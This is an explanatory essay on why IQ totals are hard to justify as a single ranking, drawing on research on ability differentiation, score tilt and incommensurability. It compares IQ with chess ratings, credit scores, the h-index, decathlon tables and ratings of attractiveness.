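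Later studies mostly agree on the direction, but the effect is often small. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) followed 17,979 American children from the start of kindergarten through fifth grade. Of its 34 estimates of whether *g* is less strongly linked to test scores at higher levels of ability, 26 supported the law, mostly weakly, two went against it and six showed no clear effect. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) found a difference in the expected direction among British twins at seven, nine and ten, but most of it could have been chance.

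*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, split by their verbal reasoning. On seven other tests, the largest component accounted for 43.6% of the variation among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If all seven tests correlated equally, those figures would imply correlations of about 0.34 and 0.26. With three such tests, doubling one weight would reverse the order of roughly 7% of pairs of children among the low scorers and 8% among the high scorers. Weights would matter slightly more among the high scorers, but not enough to make a total useless there.

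Part of the difference may come from illness, low motivation or trouble with the language rather than from how abilities are organised. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose scores suffered from such problems to varying degrees. Someone who is ill, for example, tends to do badly on every part of a test. People affected in this way are more common among the low scorers, which makes the parts correlate more closely in that group.

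The best recent evidence for a substantial effect comes from *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), which analyses the German norm samples for the Wechsler tests, a total of 4,129 people. The general factor was weaker among more able people at every age, and the effect was especially large in young adults. According to Petrova's *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (2026), Moritz Breit, who led the study, and his colleagues recommend margins of error that vary with a person's age and ability. That would be an improvement, but a wider margin around Ana's total still wouldn't show that she is much better with words than with shapes.

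### Uneven scores and different careers

The pattern of scores that a total leaves out matters mainly if it predicts something. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* (Kato and Scherbaum, 2023) compares two people who both get 1400 on the SAT, one with 700 in mathematics and 700 in verbal skills, the other with 800 and 600. Psychologists call the difference between a person's two scores "tilt". It is separate from the total, since someone with 500 and 300 has the same tilt as someone with 800 and 600.

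Tilt helps predict what people go on to do. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (Coyle, 2018) describes research on children in the top 1% of ability who took the SAT at about twelve. Their total scores predicted how far they went in education and how much they earned as adults. Their tilt predicted their field. Those stronger in mathematics were more likely to have engineering jobs and patents, while those stronger verbally were more likely to work in journalism and publish books. Coyle and his colleagues found the same pattern in a representative sample of young Americans, where the average effect of tilt on college subjects and jobs was about 0.35.

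Spatial ability matters too, although the SAT's two scores leave it out. *Utility of Predicting Group Membership and the Role of Spatial Visualization* (Humphreys, Lubinski and Yao, 1993) used data on 400,000 high school students, including a follow-up eleven years after they graduated. Two combinations of scores, spatial with mathematical and verbal with mathematical, helped to distinguish the groups the students later joined. Spatial ability was important for becoming an engineer, a physical scientist or an artist. An admissions office that used only verbal and mathematical scores could therefore overlook some promising engineers.

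However, tilt adds very little to predictions of how well people do a job once they have it. Kato and Scherbaum studied 23,994 workers in 80 jobs and checked whether people did better when their strengths matched the work. The relationship went in the expected direction in 27 of 36 comparisons, but adding tilt to *g* improved the prediction by only 0.007 on average. Lubinski has spent much of his career studying specific strengths, yet in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* (2025) he still defends general ability as an exceptionally good predictor of success.

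These findings are compatible. If mathematical people become engineers, most engineers will have a similar tilt, so tilt can't explain much of why some are better than others. Interests may also produce part of the link with careers, since a girl who enjoys mathematics will practise it more and is more likely to choose a job that uses it. An employer comparing ten qualified engineers probably loses little by ignoring tilt, but a careers adviser helping someone choose between engineering and journalism would lose most of the useful information in the scores.

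### Neither better, worse nor equal

One way to avoid choosing weights is to compare people in pairs and see who scores higher on more abilities. Ben beats Ana on spatial ability and memory, and he beats Cy on verbal and spatial ability, so he comes first. But if Ana's memory score were 107 instead of 105, nobody would come first, because Ana would beat Ben on two abilities, Ben would beat Cy on two, and Cy would beat Ana on two.

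People sometimes reason this way. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to compare three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond this one rule. He was writing about voters, but we can treat each ability as a voter that ranks people. Suppose we want a method that always produces a complete, consistent ranking, places one person above another if they score higher on every ability, and compares two people without using anyone else's scores. If there are at least three people and the method uses only their order on each ability, it can meet all these conditions only by letting one ability decide the whole ranking.

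Adding scores avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of the gaps between people as well as their order. But it has to treat a ten-point verbal gap as worth the same as a ten-point spatial gap, much as decathlon tables convert seconds and metres into points. Norming makes the two gaps equal in standard deviations, which doesn't show that they are equally valuable.

Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit measures them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that we can often compare such values anyway, but she points out that a comparison always has to be in some respect. We can't answer "Is Ana better than Ben?" until we say better at what, and "more intelligent" may be too vague to specify that.

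A judge who knows all the scores may still be unable to decide whether Ana or Ben is more intelligent. If they were equal, giving Ana one more verbal point would put her ahead, but the judge would probably still hesitate. So they don't seem to be equal, and neither seems to be ahead. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern as a sign that two options can't be compared at all.

Chang thinks two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that starts with the bad one and ends with Michelangelo. One small improvement seems unlikely to make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so Michelangelo must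 be comparable with him too, even if neither man was more creative and they weren't equally creative.

The philosopher John Broome prefers to explain such cases by vagueness. There may be no sharp point at which a sculptor stops being clearly less creative than Mozart, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap. Vagueness seems the more natural account of intelligence, since the everyday word has never had exact weights for verbal skill and memory. A test maker who chooses weights makes the word more precise, but someone else could do so with different weights. On either account, Cy's lead of a third of a point over Ben comes from the formula, and it would not show that Cy is more intelligent even if the scores had no error.

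### When there is a best set of weights

The difficulty largely disappears when the ranking has a stated purpose and can be checked against a criterion. Suppose a college wants to predict marks in technical drawing. Spatial ability correlates 0.5 with the marks, verbal ability and memory each correlate 0.3, and the three abilities correlate 0.5 with one another. The most accurate weights are nine for spatial ability and one for each of the others. They give a correlation of 0.505 with the marks, compared with 0.449 for equal weights, and rank Ben first, Cy second and Ana last. For a translation course where verbal ability correlated 0.5 with the marks and the other two abilities 0.3, the same calculation would rank Ana first, Ben second and Cy last.

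Both rankings are right for their purposes, and anyone with the data can check them. The best weights predict drawing marks only modestly better than equal weights, as Wainer would expect. When two students are picked at random, the one with the higher score gets the better drawing mark 67% of the time with the best weights and 65% of the time with equal weights. The choice of weights still matters a great deal to Ana, who shows far more promise in translation than in drawing.

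A ranking's purpose sometimes justifies ignoring most abilities. Lubinski describes how Microsoft chose researchers for its institute in Beijing by giving 2,000 scientists increasingly difficult exams in programming and mathematics until 20 were left. The exams suited the work, although they weren't a complete test of intelligence.

A criterion doesn't always determine how to weight the abilities. A medical school might want students who pass their exams, treat patients kindly and stay in the profession. If different abilities predict different outcomes, the school has to decide how much each outcome matters before it can calculate the weights. It can use data to see what it would give up under each choice, but it still has to judge which loss is acceptable.

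If the aim is only to rank people by intelligence, whether a best set of weights exists depends on what *g* is. If *g* is a common cause, the best weights are the ones that estimate it most accurately. If *g* is an index, factor analysis still supplies weights, but they reflect how closely the tests correlate, and that is no reason to value one ability more than another.

People who disagree about weights can still agree on much of the ranking. The economist Amartya Sen recommended accepting the comparisons that hold under every reasonable set of weights and leaving the rest open. Suppose everyone agrees that none of three abilities deserves more than twice the weight of another. If the abilities correlate 0.5, about 85% of pairs of people can then be ranked, compared with 50% under dominance alone. Ben stays ahead of Dee even if her verbal score rises to 109. Ana, Ben and Cy remain unranked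 against one another, so a school with one place to give them would have to choose based on the purpose of the place.

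## How chess ratings, credit scores and other rankings compare

Chess federations, lenders, universities and athletics officials, like schools, turn several facts about a person into one place on a list, and most people privately do the same with faces. Some of these rankings cause hardly any argument, and applying the same checks to them as to IQ helps to show where the trouble with IQ comes from.

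Height is the easiest case. Everyone agrees what it is, and a measuring rod gives a higher reading for a taller child because the child is taller. A centimetre is also the same length anywhere on the scale, so a stick that fills the gap between 150 and 160 cm will fill the gap between 180 and 190 cm. Two careful nurses measuring the same person will usually agree to within about a centimetre, which is roughly how much people shrink between morning and evening.

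Height in centimetres can be measured without comparing a person to a norm sample. Young Dutch men are on average nearly 20 cm taller than they were in the mid-nineteenth century, and we know this because the centimetre has stayed the same length. If army doctors had recorded only IQ-style scores, with the average reset to 100 for each generation, their records would not show this increase.

### Chess ratings

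The Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that most chess organisations use. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score in a game between them is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5, 10 to that power is 0.316, and A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. Over 100 games, A might reach 76 points with 62 wins, 28 draws and 10 losses.

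After each game, a chess player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, sets K at 20 for most established adult players below 2,400. With K at 20, a player rated 200 points above their opponent gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat.

Chess ratings use the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a question. The opponent's rating is the equivalent of the question's difficulty, and about 174 points equal one unit on Rasch's scale. The zero and the size of a point are conventions, and FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one". But a difference in ratings has a definite meaning that a difference in IQ lacks, because a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76% whether the two are rated 1,800 and 1,600 or 2,400 and 2,200.

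That prediction was wrong, and FIDE could find out because its members kept playing. The statistician Jeff Sonas compared, for FIDE, five years of games with the formula. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that favourites who were 200 points ahead scored only 68%. Players rated near 1,000 scored 19% against opponents near 1,400, although FIDE's table predicted 8%. Sonas concluded that the ratings were too spread out, after first thinking that favourites were underperforming and then that the table was at fault. Between 1,000 and 2,000, the real differences in strength were only about 60% of the published ones.

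He traced the problem mainly to newcomers, many of them children, whose first ratings were too low. These newcomers took points from established players, who became underrated in turn and took points from others. In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2,000 by 40% of its distance from 2,000, so that 1,500 became 1,700 and 1,700 became 1,820. The gap between those two players shrank from 200 points to 120. Elo's formula predicts that the favourite will score 67% with a 120-point lead, which is very close to what favourites had actually been scoring. FIDE also began to count two imaginary draws against 1,800-rated opponents in each newcomer's first rating.

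Even with these repairs, the formula is only an approximation. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested it on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Scrabble and Go. If the formula were exactly right, knowing two players' separate ratings would not improve a prediction based on the difference between them. It improved predictions in all eight datasets, so they rejected the formula.

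Yet in seven of the eight, chess among them, the best forecasts came from Elo or a close relative that also gives each player a single strength rating. Systems that describe a player with several numbers usually did worse, mainly because most people play too few games to estimate several numbers well. An earlier open contest to beat Elo's forecasts had a similar result. The winner kept one rating per player and focused mainly on not reading too much into limited data, as Sismanis (2010) explains in *How I won the "Chess Ratings - Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition*.

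A chess player's rating is less exact than it looks. Suppose a woman's strength never changes, she always plays opponents of equal strength, and she draws 28% of her games. With a K-factor of 20, each win or loss moves her rating by about 10 points, but a rating 35 points too high falls by only about 1 point a game on average. By a rough calculation, runs of good and bad results will typically leave her rating about 35 points too high or too low. FIDE publishes ratings without a margin of error, though some online sites use the Glicko system, which calculates one.

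### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A single rating for each player can't describe players who beat one another in a circle. Suppose Lena scores 75% against Max, Max scores 75% against Nils, and Nils scores 75% against Lena, perhaps because each has a favourite opening that troubles the next. A score of 75% corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points, so Lena would have to be rated both 382 points above Nils and 191 points below him.

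- If Lena and Nils never meet, Lena's rating settles 382 points above his. The formula then expects her to score 90% against him, when she would really score 25%.
- If Lena and Max never meet, Max comes first, Nils second and Lena last.
- If all three meet equally often, they end up level.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever players' true chances of winning don't fit the Elo formula, at least two ways of pairing them lead to different final ratings. This can happen even when there is no circle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. For example, A may do worse against C than A's lead over B and B's lead over C would together predict.

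Circles seem to occur in chess. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used records of more than a billion online games and found circles most often at ratings between 1,300 and 1,700, and less often among the strongest and weakest players. They suggest that players get stuck at this level because so many styles there have a counter. However, they compared narrow bands of ratings, not individuals, and neighbouring bands score so close to 50% against each other that chance alone could produce some of the circles. Circles are still rare enough for single ratings to forecast results well.

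### Better players, same ratings

If every chess player improved by the same amount, nobody's rating would change. Something like this may have happened in 2020, when a much stronger chess program, Stockfish 12, became freely available for analysing games. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million tournament games and found that draws rose from about 24% to 28%. This may reflect better play, since strong players have always drawn more than weak ones. After Stockfish 12's release, players rated 2,000 drew about as often as players rated 2,144 had before, but the median rating fell slightly, from 1,951 to 1,928.

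The falling standard of ratings that Sonas describes can't explain this alone, because the same pairs of players also drew more often than they used to, and changing two players' ratings doesn't change how they play each other. The timing fits the new program as a cause, but Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no record of the moves or of who used the program, so part of the cause may be that players learned safer openings.

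IQ norms hide improvement, as chess ratings do, but in chess the draws left evidence of it. Go games almost never end in draws, so researchers studying Go had to judge the quality of the moves instead.

### Credit scores and the loans nobody made

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. According to *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024), the usual American models define default as being at least 90 days late on any debt within the next two years. The 90-day cutoff is a convention, and someone 89 days late is not counted as defaulting, but it gives the score a single outcome to predict. Psychologists have no comparable outcome for intelligence. The scoring companies disclose the main ingredients of their formulas but keep the rest secret. Payment history accounts for about 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed for 30%, the length of a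 person's credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types for 10% each.

The usual measure of success is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so guessing would give 50%. Albanesi and Vamossy found an average of about 85% for a widely used score and 91% for their own machine-learning model, which used the same kind of credit records. By the standard of their model, the conventional score put 41% of people in the wrong risk category. These mistakes matter because the default rate was 22% in the near-prime category, 44% in subprime and 68% in deep subprime.

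Credit scores only rank people. A difference of 50 points has no fixed meaning in money or in risk, so lenders have to look up how often people at each score have defaulted.

The score is also less accurate for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the credit records of 50 million Americans and found that the AUC was 7% lower for mortgage applicants from ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter by income than for the rest. Building a separate model for each group hardly helped. About half of the gap came from what was in the records. Many of these applicants had "thin files", with few loans or only a few years of history, and others had past defaults or only one type of loan.

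Albanesi and Vamossy argue that better models can help, since theirs improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. Their conclusion differs from Blattner and Nelson's, perhaps partly because Blattner and Nelson's models only matched the commercial score, while Albanesi and Vamossy's beat it. But no model can learn from loans that a person never had, and some people have too little history to get any score. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* gives an official estimate that 25.3 million American adults, or 9.8%, had a credit record but no score in 2020.

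When a lender uses a credit score to decide who gets a loan, no one can check the score's predictions about the applicants it rejects. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the lender accepts the 700 with the best scores, and 35 of them (5%) default. The lender's records would be the same whether 60 or 150 of the other 300 would have defaulted.

In the job studies, missing applicants can make a test look less predictive than it is, but in lending they can have the opposite effect. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a score built from accepted borrowers, and then tested on other accepted borrowers, is never tested on the kinds of people the lender turned away, so it looks more accurate than it will be among all applicants. They could check this because they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random, which few lenders want to do. Methods that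 guess how rejected applicants would have behaved improved the scores only modestly, but a more realistic estimate of a score's accuracy helped the lender decide how many people to accept and raised profits by about 8%.

Blattner and Nelson found two other ways to learn about rejected applicants. Most rejected mortgage applicants had a car loan, a credit card or other debt, so the researchers could check whether they kept up those payments. They also used the timing of government inspections that check whether banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an inspection, which let the researchers see whether people just below the usual standard repaid their loans.

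Rejecting loan applicants can also keep their credit scores inaccurate. Someone without a loan can't build up a record of repaying one, so the next lender has just as little information. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gaps in mortgage approval by up to half.

### Counting citations

In 2005 the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, a single number to summarize a scientist's published work. It is the largest number h for which h of the scientist's papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose papers have 50, 20, 9, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four papers have at least four citations but there aren't five with at least five. Someone with four papers cited four times each also gets 4, while someone with only two papers, each cited 1,000 times, gets 2.

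Anyone with the same database will calculate the same h-index, so it easily passes the test of consistent marking. It is less clear what the h-index measures. Universities use it in hiring and promotion as a guide to scientific merit, but citations also depend on the scientist's age and the field's size and citation habits. Biologists, for example, generally cite more papers than mathematicians do. An h-index also can't fall when a scientist stops doing good work.

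Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared researchers' h-indexes with their scientific awards. They found that the correlation had weakened substantially, and associated this with changes in the number of authors per paper. If 1,000 physicists sign the same 100 papers, and each paper has 100 citations, all 1,000 get an h-index of at least 100, including any who contributed very little. Koltun and Hafner found that dividing each paper's citations among its authors largely restores the correlation. Each physicist in the example would then get a tenth of a citation per paper, so the 100 papers would add nothing to anyone's index.

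Awards are an imperfect standard for judging the h-index, since committees may favour famous people and fashionable subjects. Psychologists first checked Binet's scale against a similar standard, teachers' opinions. But the h-index formula stayed the same while its relation to awards weakened, so a university can't judge from the formula alone what a score of 40 means today.

### Ten events and one total

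A decathlete competes in ten events over two days, and officials convert each result into points. For the 100 metres, with the time t in seconds, the formula is

points = 25.4347 × (18 − t)^1.81

A time of 11.00 seconds leaves 7 inside the brackets. Seven to the power of 1.81 is 33.86, and multiplying by 25.4347 gives 861 points after officials drop the fraction. A time of 11.50 seconds scores 753 points and 10.50 scores 975, so improving from 11.00 to 10.50 adds slightly more points (114) than improving from 11.50 to 11.00 (108).

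For the long jump, with the distance d in centimetres, the formula is

points = 0.14354 × (d − 220)^1.4

In the decathlon, a long jump of 7.00 metres earns 814 points and one of 7.47 metres earns 927. Those extra 47 centimetres are worth almost exactly as much as improving from 11.00 to 10.50 seconds in the 100 metres. The sport's governing body chose the point values, partly so that good performances in different events would earn similar points, and it could have chosen others. The choice of events also affects the total score, because the 100 metres, 400 metres, hurdles and long jump all reward sprinting speed.

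A change in the decathlon's scoring tables has even decided who held a world record. At the 1984 Olympics, Britain's Daley Thompson scored 8,797 points, one fewer than the record of Jürgen Hingsen of West Germany. Officials later re-examined the photograph of his hurdles race and gave him the missing point, tying the record. When the governing body introduced new tables in 1985, the same performances were worth 8,847 points for Thompson and 8,832 for Hingsen, so Thompson held the record alone.

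This caused much less trouble than a similar change to an intelligence test would. The tables are public, all the athletes know them before they start, and whoever gets the most points wins. The total doesn't have to estimate an underlying athletic ability, so officials can award the medals even if people disagree about whether the champion is the world's greatest athlete.

### How far people agree about faces

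Researchers usually measure attractiveness by showing photographs to a group of people and averaging their ratings. The averages are remarkably stable, and for years psychologists took this to mean that people largely agree about beauty. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argues that they had misunderstood a statistic. Cronbach's alpha, named after the same Lee Cronbach, shows how reliable the average of a whole group of raters is. If there are n raters and any two of them correlate r, it is

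n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 40 people rate faces and the correlation between any two raters is only 0.25, the reliability of their average rating is 10/10.75, or 0.93. A second group of 40 similar people would rank the faces in nearly the same order, although two individuals might often disagree.

To separate shared from private taste, researchers can ask people to rate the same faces twice. If everyone gives a face a high rating both times, that is shared taste. If one man gives it a 7 both times while the average is 5, his extra 2 points are private taste. Differences between a person's two ratings are error. In three experiments, Hönekopp found about as much private taste as shared. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the same methods to abstract art and found that private taste was particularly strong there.

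If half of the stable variation in ratings of faces is shared, two people's tastes correlate at 0.5, and they will agree about which of two random faces is more attractive about two times in three. That is well above chance, but far less often than two people using a tape measure would agree about which of two objects is longer.

Private taste seems to come mostly from experience. *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Neuroscience News) describes a study in which even identical twins disagreed about which faces were attractive, mainly because of experiences unique to each person. *Social influences on the beautiful face* (Mind Hacks, 2008) reports research showing that friends and relatives agree more than strangers do, so people who share a social life may also come to share a taste. A face's average rating therefore depends on the raters as well as the face. One group might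 give it 6.2 and another 5.1 without either being mistaken.

### Chasing the number

People who know that a number matters will try to raise it, sometimes without improving what it is supposed to measure. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The applicants who dropped the humanities to raise their MCAT scores are one example, and there are several in chess.

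The Candidates Tournament decides who may challenge the world champion, and one of its eight places goes to a player with a high rating. In 2022 the Chinese grandmaster Ding Liren had a high enough rating but had played too few recent games, so he played 26 in a month at events that his federation organised. In 2023 Alireza Firouzja won all seven of his games at a local tournament in France to secure the place, according to TarjeiJS in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*.

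*Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura gained nine rating points in 2025 from 11 wins in two American state championships, against opponents rated as low as 1,800. This led FIDE, the chess federation, to change its rules. It had treated any gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, which capped a favourite's expected score at 92%. Sonas had found that players rated between 2,600 and 2,799 actually scored 96.5% against opponents below 2,000, so a strong grandmaster could expect to gain about 5 points from 13 such games. From October 2025, FIDE used the full gap for players rated 2,650 or above. Their expected score against very weak opponents rose to practically 100%, so they could now expect to lose about 5 points from the same 13 games.

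The new rule stops players from collecting easy points, but it makes the forecast too high for the stronger player instead of too low, since even the best grandmasters sometimes draw with amateurs. Sonas suggested that a cap of 500 or 600 points would probably match real results better. Leading players now also have a reason to avoid open tournaments, which reduces the number of games they play against everyone else. FIDE's *Blend of generations* confirms that Nakamura still qualified for the 2026 tournament by rating.

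Borrowers can also set out to raise their scores. Paying bills on time raises a borrower's score and makes them a safer customer, but taking out a car loan just to broaden their mix of credit may raise it without making them any safer. In Albanesi and Vamossy's model, the mix of loans explained only 5% of the variation in people's ranking, half as much as in the conventional score. Scientists can raise their scores by citing their own papers or adding one another as authors. A child who practises number series for weeks before an IQ test may improve their score more than their reasoning.

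Chasing a number does harm only when the number is supposed to stand for something else. A decathlete can study the scoring tables and train for the events that offer the most extra points without cheating or distorting anything, because the aim of the decathlon is to earn points.

### The rankings side by side

| Ranking | Agreed definition | Known cause of the score | Order or amount | Error for one person | Same meaning across groups | External criterion | Source of the weights |
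|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Yes | Yes, the person's height | Amount | About 1 cm | Yes | None needed | None needed |
| Chess rating | Yes, strength in winning games | Game results | Differences predict results, roughly | About 35 points | Only among players linked by games | The next game | Published formula |
| Credit score | Yes, risk of default | Credit records, through a secret formula | Order | Larger for thin files | Less accurate for some groups | Repayment, if someone lends | Mostly past defaults |
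| h-index | Of the number, but not of merit | Citations, which have many causes | A count of papers, but not an amount of merit | Depends on the database | No, fields differ | Awards, less closely than before | Hirsch's rule |
| Decathlon points | Yes, by rule | Ten measured performances | Amount of points, by convention | Tiny for the result itself | Yes, under the same tables | None needed to pick a winner | Published tables |
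| Attractiveness rating | No | The face and the raters' tastes | Order at best | Smaller with more raters | No, raters differ | Only other opinions | Each rater's taste |
| IQ | Partly | Disputed | Order; amounts unproven | About 3 points, more between tests | Not always, especially across generations | School and work, imperfectly | Test makers or factor analysis |

People argue least about a ranking when the activity shows who is ahead. A chess player who thinks her rating is too low can raise it by winning tournament games, and nobody has to agree on a theory of chess talent first. Players quarrel with FIDE about the 400-point rule, but they can use game results to show which rule predicts better.

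Like a chess rating, a credit score can be tested, in its case by whether the borrower repays, but only if a lender approves a loan. A rejected applicant who would have repaid can't prove it, so a mistaken score can last much longer than an undeserved chess rating.

A ranking can also avoid most disputes if everyone accepts that its rules are a convention, as in the decathlon. Publishing the rules isn't enough. Hirsch's formula for the h-index is simpler than any decathlon table and just as public, but universities use the result to judge merit, which the formula doesn't define. A list headed "scientists by h-index" would be as hard to dispute as decathlon totals, but people would argue about the same list if it were headed "best scientists".

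IQ scores can't be checked against results as fully as chess ratings or credit scores can. No single match can settle which of two ten-year-olds is more intelligent. They can compete at chess, arithmetic or vocabulary, but someone still has to decide how much each contest counts. Schools and employers can check whether IQ predicts marks or supervisors' ratings, as lenders check whether credit scores predict repayment, but marks and ratings are only partial evidence of intelligence. Test makers could present IQ as a total on a published set of tasks with published weights, like a decathlon score. Parents would then have little reason to dispute a child's score of 115, but they could still ask why a school should choose pupils by that total.
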